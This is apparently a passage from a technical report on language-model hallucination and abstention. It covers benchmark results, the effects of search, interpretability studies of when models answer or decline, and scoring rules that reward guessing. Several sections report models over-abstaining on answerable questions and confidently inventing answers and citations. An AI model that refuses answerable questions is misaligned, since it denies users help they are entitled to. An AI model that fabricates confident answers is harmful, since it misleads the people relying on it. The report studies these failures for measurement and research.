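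An automated judge splits each reply into claims and searches for the cited source, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole reply. To limit the cost, the researchers sampled 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and five claims per reply.

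| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate of the 17 configurations, all using models released in 2025. Search did not help in every field, as Claude's rate rose slightly in programming and GPT-5.2's rose slightly in law.

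The 30% average combines a share of claims with a share of whole programming replies, so it is not the percentage of the model's statements that were false. The judge also fails a claim if the source supports only part of it or if the citation gives the wrong year. Such a citation still misleads a reader who follows it, but the claim itself may be true. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

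In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their earlier mistakes, and found that some false references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 such references, but DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated only 16 of 433, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model that wrote them had instructions to make them specific. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, as requests narrowed from a whole program to a fix for one function.

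Larger models did better. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, and it also fell with size across Anthropic's three model sizes.

The effect of reasoning was less regular. It lowered the average from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but did not help DeepSeek's model. More reasoning was not always better than less. On legal questions GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at all three settings tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning produces longer replies with more references, and so more chances for error. But they sampled the same number of claims from each reply, so longer replies should raise the rate only if the additional claims are also less reliable.

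In a separate test of 350 short questions, the researchers compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and more likely to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains enough about an obscure work to encourage a guess, but too little for the guess to be right.

### What documents and search correct, and what they leave

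In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. If it finds a page saying that Mia Holdner was born in March, the probability of "March" might rise from 25% to nearly 100%, although the model's parameters haven't changed. Retrieval mainly prevents factuality errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge. It works very well for short questions with one clear answer, such as those in SimpleQA, on which Fan and colleagues put the accuracy of GPT-5 with reasoning and web search at 95.1%.

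The answer can still be unfaithful to the page. HalluHard separates the two problems on its research questions:

| Share of claims that fail (%) | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, most references were real, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims were still not supported by the sources it cited. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper as saying that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues think this happened partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found and so may have cited papers without receiving the full text. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more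 often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read online.

Models do better when they are given a single document to summarize. Vectara, which runs a public hallucination leaderboard for this task, replaced its original dataset because so many models had similarly high scores. Search results are harder to work from because they may include a page about a different person with the same name, or two pages that give different dates. The model then has to judge which text to rely on, and it may have no good basis for doing so.

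### What search does to abstention

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. They matched the answerable and unanswerable questions for length and similarity of meaning. Their definition of abstention is broader than this report's because it includes replies that express uncertainty or add an essential caveat.

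| Type of question | Unanswerable example | Right answers to answerable questions, without → with search | Abstention on unanswerable questions, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |

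Access to search raised the models' average share of correct answers by 13 points, to 69%, but lowered abstention on unanswerable questions from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Among the other eight, abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Even without search, all nine models abstained on fewer than a third of the questions with missing context, so search worsened an existing problem.

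The retrieved text had a much larger effect. The researchers had a language model label each document as appearing to support an answer or as indicating that the question couldn't be answered. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the labeled evidence appeared to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of it indicated that the question couldn't be answered. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated this, because people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. The link between the documents and abstention is a correlation, and questions that attract such pages may be easier to recognize as unanswerable anyway. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents indicating that each question was unanswerable, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the searches seldom ranked them highly.

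Models also kept searching after it had stopped helping. As the researchers raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off at about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. To measure the waste, they computed a cost in tokens for each correct response, with an appropriate abstention counting as correct:

cost per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses

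Costs are totals over the whole test. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its cost, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy rose by half a point and abstention fell by 1.2 points. The drop in abstention is only about seven questions, so it is weak evidence that reasoning itself discourages abstention. Searching a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia raised the cost to 3.6 times as much on average.

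Earlier turns also had an effect here, and this design isolated it better than HalluHard's because the final question stayed the same while the conversation before it changed. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. Earlier turns can therefore make a model more likely to guess even when they contain no false statement for it to repeat.

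Changing the instructions raised abstention by more than search had lowered it. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

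## What happens inside the network when a model answers or declines

In the search experiments above, telling a model that it could abstain made it abstain more often, and giving it a search tool made it abstain slightly less often. Both changes affected only the input, so the network must compute something from its input that influences whether it answers or abstains. Researchers have started to trace that computation, mostly in small open models.

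A transformer represents each token as a vector. In Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, the vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

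A feature is a pattern in this internal activity that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. It often corresponds to a direction, and the vector extends further in that direction when the feature is more active. Many studies find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers test whether a feature affects the reply by strengthening or suppressing it, which is called steering.

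### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for its MLPs, made up of 30 million features, and used it to trace which features contributed to a reply. The substitute is only approximate, so they checked the result by changing the features in Claude itself.

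Without chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the chat, features related to sport raised the score for naming a sport, but "can't answer" features raised the score for an apology by more. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, which suggests that they are on by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further.

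When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account with several interventions:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" strengthened | Claude names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
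| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" suppressed | Claude sometimes gives a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" strengthened | Claude still does not decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" strongly suppressed | Claude eventually declines |

The last row concerns a natural hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. Claude declined when asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher who co-wrote the study. The mechanism seems to misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. This might be why the models in HalluHard's short-question test guessed more about obscure real works than about invented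 ones.

The third row does not fit the account, since strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features should have made Claude decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They selected their examples from the cases where the method worked, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

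### Known and unknown names in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One feature was active for "12 Angry Men" and another for the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". These two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

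Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost every question in a set about unknown names. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature had less effect overall, but it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Both features also changed how strongly attention heads in later layers focused on the name. These heads normally retrieve facts associated with the name, so the "unknown" feature may interfere with recall as well as encourage abstention.

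Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, yet they affected whether the chat model abstained. This suggests that pretraining had already produced a signal of unfamiliarity, and that post-training then connected this signal to replies such as "I don't have access to that information".

However, steering can push a feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) checked whether the same Gemma features matter at normal strength. Ferrando's form of steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. When Che and Li set the "unknown" feature to a high value within its normal range, abstention on 400 new questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

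In another test, 148 questions about known names were paired with similar ones about unknown names. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Copying the value of the "unknown" feature from the unknown-name question to its partner reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points, and copying the "known" feature reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly distinguishable from zero. Copying a set of grammar features in another small model reproduced 95% of the difference between singular and plural verbs, so the test can detect larger effects.

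Another experiment compared questions that used a common name and a rare name for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying the network's entire internal state at the end of the name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. Familiarity evidently affects the model's behavior, but mostly not through these two features. Near-universal abstention under steering is therefore weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

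### The commit-abstain margin

Not every unanswerable question contains an unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining more directly, using the scores for the first token of the reply. They put 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", into an abstention set. All other tokens went into a commitment set. The commit-abstain margin for an input x is

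Δ(x) = highest score in the commitment set − highest score in the abstention set

Suppose a user asks what month Mia Holdner was born in. The highest-scoring token in the commitment set is "April", at 14.25, and the highest in the abstention set is "Unfortunately", at 11.00 (the scores are invented). The margin is +3.25, so greedy decoding starts the reply with "April". Token probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so "April" is about 26 times as probable as "Unfortunately". If "Unfortunately" had scored 16.00, the margin would have been −1.75 and the model would have begun to abstain.

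The first token usually indicates whether the model will answer or decline. The sign of the margin matched the model's behavior in the full reply in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then declined.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They took 1,000 questions, half of them answerable, from each of three datasets, which make questions unanswerable in different ways:

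- KUQ asks about things that nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage that seems relevant but does not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require several documents and leaves one of them out.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' internal activity carried information about whether a question was answerable. Even so, the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and regard it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

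### Early build-up and late correction

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the vector from which the network computes the scores. If the final rescaling step is held fixed, the margin is therefore a sum of their contributions, plus a small remainder κ:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

A positive v pushes the model towards answering and a negative v towards abstaining. For example, one question in KUQ is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels this an open research question, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Yes", with a margin of +7.94. A single MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27, more than the whole margin.

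To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, once with pressure to close every gate and once with pressure to open every gate. They labeled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They left out components whose gates followed the pressure.

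The remaining components are called the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's attention heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. In the three models tested, considering up to four times as many candidates barely changed the circuit.

In all ten models, components that promoted answering outnumbered those that promoted abstaining over the first 60% of the layers. Even when the model went on to abstain, the margin in favour of answering grew until about 80% of the way through the network, then dropped sharply below zero. When the model wrongly answered, the margin grew until about 90%, and the correction that followed was too weak to reverse it.

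Amplifying the components gave similar results. Strengthening abstention-promoting components to up to three times their normal level reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 30% to 20%, but raised over-abstention from 32% to 42%. Even when these components were a thousand times stronger, the models still leaned towards answering about 26% of the unanswerable questions. By contrast, amplifying commitment-promoting components that much almost eliminated over-abstention.

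The labels can mislead because they depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions. An "abstention-promoting" component can therefore push towards answering on both. On average, removing these components turned abstentions into answers more often than the reverse, but the opposite happened in four of the ten models. Removing the commitment-promoting components also produced more answers, contrary to what their label implies. The timing of the build-up is better established than the division of the components into two opposing groups.

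### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, and to abstain if the estimate was too low. On test questions, this policy raised decision accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%. Decision accuracy is the share of questions on which the model rightly chose to answer or abstain, regardless of whether its answers were true.

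The gain came mostly from less over-abstention. The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following averages over the ten models:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered, default → policy | Answerable questions declined, default → policy |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |
| Average | 30% → 24% | 32% → 13% |

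On MuSiQue, the policy more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered. Accuracy still improved, because the models had been declining nearly half of the answerable questions without it. A developer who cares more about avoiding false answers could set a stricter cut-off, but the policy would then reduce over-abstention by less.

A policy trained on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only 69%, so the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's internal activity much more broadly, reached 79% with the same training questions. Useful information about answerability is therefore not confined to the circuit. (A later section compares such detectors as practical tools.)

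The policy may partly be detecting the style of the questions, since a question about an unsolved problem often reads differently from one with a known answer. Its average accuracy was 92% on KUQ and, without further training, 76% on SelfAware, another set of questions with no definitive answer. The SelfAware accuracy was still 9 points better than the default. The SelfAware tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

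### Directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge

The circuit study treated all unanswerable questions alike. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked separately at ambiguous questions and questions about things the model cannot know. For each cause they wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that makes abstention appropriate:

| Cause | Should abstain | Should answer |
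|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |

They ran 64 pairs for each cause through Qwen3-4B and recorded the vector at the last token of each question. They averaged the vectors for each column, subtracted the "should answer" average from the "should abstain" average, and scaled the difference to a length of 1 to get an abstention direction. For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, with a "should abstain" average of (3, 1) and a "should answer" average of (0, 5), the difference would be (3, −4), which has a length of 5, and the direction would be (0.6, −0.8).

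To steer the model, they multiplied this direction by 16 and added it to or subtracted it from the model's vectors at one layer. They tested the effect on 128 new pairs per cause. At some of the middle layers, adding the direction increased abstention for both causes, and subtracting it reduced abstention. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. In one case, the model had confidently answered an ambiguous question about a bill and the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, the model noted the ambiguity in its reasoning and asked the user which bill they meant.

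Adding a direction also increased over-abstention, because it pushes the model towards abstaining on every question, including those it could answer. Steering is thus a poor safeguard unless another mechanism controls when it is applied. At twice the strength, more than 10% of replies also broke down, for instance by repeating the same token.

The two directions were mostly distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 at the layers where each worked best (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They also partly overlapped with the direction associated with safety refusal, so a change meant to affect one kind of declining can affect another.

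Clear and ambiguous questions did not separate well in the network's middle layers, whereas questions about real and invented things did. A model may therefore have a weaker internal signal of ambiguity than of missing knowledge, which would fit how rarely models abstained in the search experiments when a question lacked context. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the ambiguous pairs differ by only a word or two while the real and invented pairs name different things. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, on questions built in the same way as those that produced the directions. They also did not measure whether the directions matter at the strengths that occur naturally, where Che and Li found that the name features had small effects.

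### Errors that look like recall

These experiments make it likely that many hallucinations occur even though the network contains some sign that it should abstain. The evidence is strongest for unanswerable questions and invented names, where researchers built the problem into the question. It is weaker for answerable questions that the model gets wrong, which Nguyen and colleagues excluded from their study. The models tested are small or old compared with the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the details may not apply to them.

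Some errors leave little sign inside the network. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two false completions. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might write that she was born in Portland. It might also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The second error leaves little sign because it uses the same association that lets the model correctly say that Obama studied in Chicago.

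To separate errors driven by an association with the name from other errors, they gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences to complete, then stopped later tokens from attending to the name. They classed an error as driven by an association if this changed the model's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

Inside the network, the association errors closely resembled correct recall. For Llama, detectors distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Sorting the errors this way may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because it selects errors that depend on the name as heavily as correct answers do. But the resemblance also appeared in parts of the network that the researchers had not used for sorting.

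Association errors were most common on popular subjects, where they made up 14% of Llama's completions, compared with 1% for the least popular. A safeguard that relies on a subject being unfamiliar would therefore miss many of them. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline, it abstained on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association errors.

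## When declining is better than guessing

Even a model with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty needs a rule for when to decline. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out such a rule for pattern recognition systems that can either classify an input or reject it. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, Chow assigned a penalty to each mistake and each rejection. The system should reject an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it.

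To apply the rule to questions, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the correctness threshold, t. Take a model that is 60% sure that PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain:

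| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure scores 0.6 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3, the same scores as in the negative-marking version with L = 3. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version that rewards abstaining because it is easier to explain.

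*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer at L = 3 because its estimated gain is 0.2 points per question, but it will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

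Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. This is equivalent to setting L to 0, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. They assume that a question has a finite number of possible replies, that at least one of them is right, and that abstentions earn nothing. Whatever the model believes, the probabilities that the individual replies are right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has some chance of earning the point.

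Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people about whom a model knows nothing. A model that always abstains scores 0, while one that names a random date every time gets about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, so its accuracy is 0.3 percentage points higher. Guessing also raises the expected score of a model that can search the web, whenever the search finds nothing. The same is true under the 1-or-0 rewards used to train reasoning models, which, as an earlier section described, give nothing for abstaining.

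In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, each combine several existing tests. The other two are the leaderboards of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
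| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software fix that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

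Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may still score fabrication higher than abstention. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user, which would fit "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well a model's stated confidence is calibrated, but a model could score perfectly on calibration by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence in every answer.

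The survey is small and covers the leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating that year, and the full HELM suite contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Some newer scores penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, covered in a later section, also deducts points for wrong answers.

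### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Its designers did not intend accuracy to be the only score. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that leaves a question alone when it is not confident of the answer. Developers have often reported the accuracy figure anyway. OpenAI used two of its own models to show what that figure hides. The last row adds the average score with an error penalty of 1:

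| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers (the error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| *Score at L = 1* | −0.04 | −0.51 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

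For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison with o4-mini, this time calling the other model GPT-5-mini, and got a similar result. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%, close to o4-mini's.

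GPT-5-mini's low error rate had therefore come from abstaining, not from getting many more answers right. It had also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, which added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. Only about 9% of these extra guesses were right, so declining them made sense at any penalty for wrong answers above roughly 0.1.

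### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, meaning that each test question comes with its scoring rules. Some exams for people already work like this. OpenAI's preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, all of which have had announced penalties for wrong answers. For a language model, the rubric is a sentence or two added to the prompt. It can set a threshold, such as abstaining if the chance of being right is below 75%, with 75% of a point for abstaining. It can also give the penalty instead. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 100 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold for answering at 99%.

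Penalizing errors is an old idea, but stating the penalty in the prompt lets a single model do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. If a test doesn't state the penalty, the higher it is, the more it favors cautious models over bold ones, so developers would have to agree on one correct penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also propose adding these rubrics to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests exist but have struggled to gain traction, according to Stanford's AI Index, which the preprint quotes. Kalai and colleagues argue that even a perfect hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

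### The experiment in *Nature*

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would make it more attractive to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all of SimpleQA and four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the instructions for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the exact version is uncertain.)

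The method was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The baseline without the check was the average score of the same two answers. GPT-4.1 graded all responses.

They first asked the questions with no mention of scoring. The arrows show the change when the check was added, and the error rates follow from the published scores:

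| Question only | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cares about an accuracy ranking would leave it out. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones it avoided. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the check raises that model's score when the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. For GPT-5, the penalty has to be more than about a quarter of a point.

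The researchers then added a rubric with a threshold of 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The table gives the scores at L = 0 and 1 with and without it. The last two columns show the models without the check at the higher penalties, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes them from the paper's extended data:

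| Open rubric | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3, no check | L = 9, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The gains at L = 0 came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that a system that knows the scoring can use a second answer to improve its score at any penalty, but it does not show that checking for agreement raises accuracy.

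At L = 3 and L = 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. With one exception, though, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At L = 9, GPT-5 scored −1.34 and Grok 4 scored −1.19 when the prompts described the scoring, while their answers to the plain questions would have scored about −3.5 and −3.7. The size of the shortfall also depends on the scale. Measured in the abstention rewards that the prompts described, Claude Opus 4.5 earned about 0.80 points per question at the highest threshold, where constant abstention earns 0.90.

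### What a stated penalty leaves out

People who ask a chatbot what PGGB stands for don't say how bad a wrong answer would be, so the model has to infer the stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that tests that don't state their scoring rules are closer to real use. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for an elevator could kill someone. OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions, but doesn't specify by how much in the published guidelines for its models.

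The preprint replies that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but that harm varies too much between tasks and users for developers to agree on a penalty. A stated threshold makes the scoring objective even if someone picks the number at random. That is a good defense of open rubrics as a test, but the experiment did not measure whether a model that adjusts well to stated penalties would also give fewer false answers to users who state none.

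A single penalty also treats all errors alike. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an elevator's capacity, with a 35% chance that its figure is too low, which would merely inconvenience people, and a 5% chance that it is dangerously high. With a flat penalty of 1, the model should answer, because it would score 0.2 points on average. If the penalty for the dangerous error is 20 instead, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.35 − 1.0 = −0.75, and the model should abstain. The simple threshold t can't handle this case, but Chow's rule can, because it compares expected losses and allows different errors to have different penalties.

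Many replies do not fit the categories of right, wrong and abstaining. A model asked for a birthday might say "sometime in autumn", which may be true and of some use. The preprint would count a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is entirely invented, though it says that degrees of error would be more natural. It calls its three categories a "false trichotomy", but defends them as an improvement on right and wrong alone because they at least allow for "I don't know". The *Nature* paper adds that it would be desirable to adapt tests to phrases such as "I would guess".

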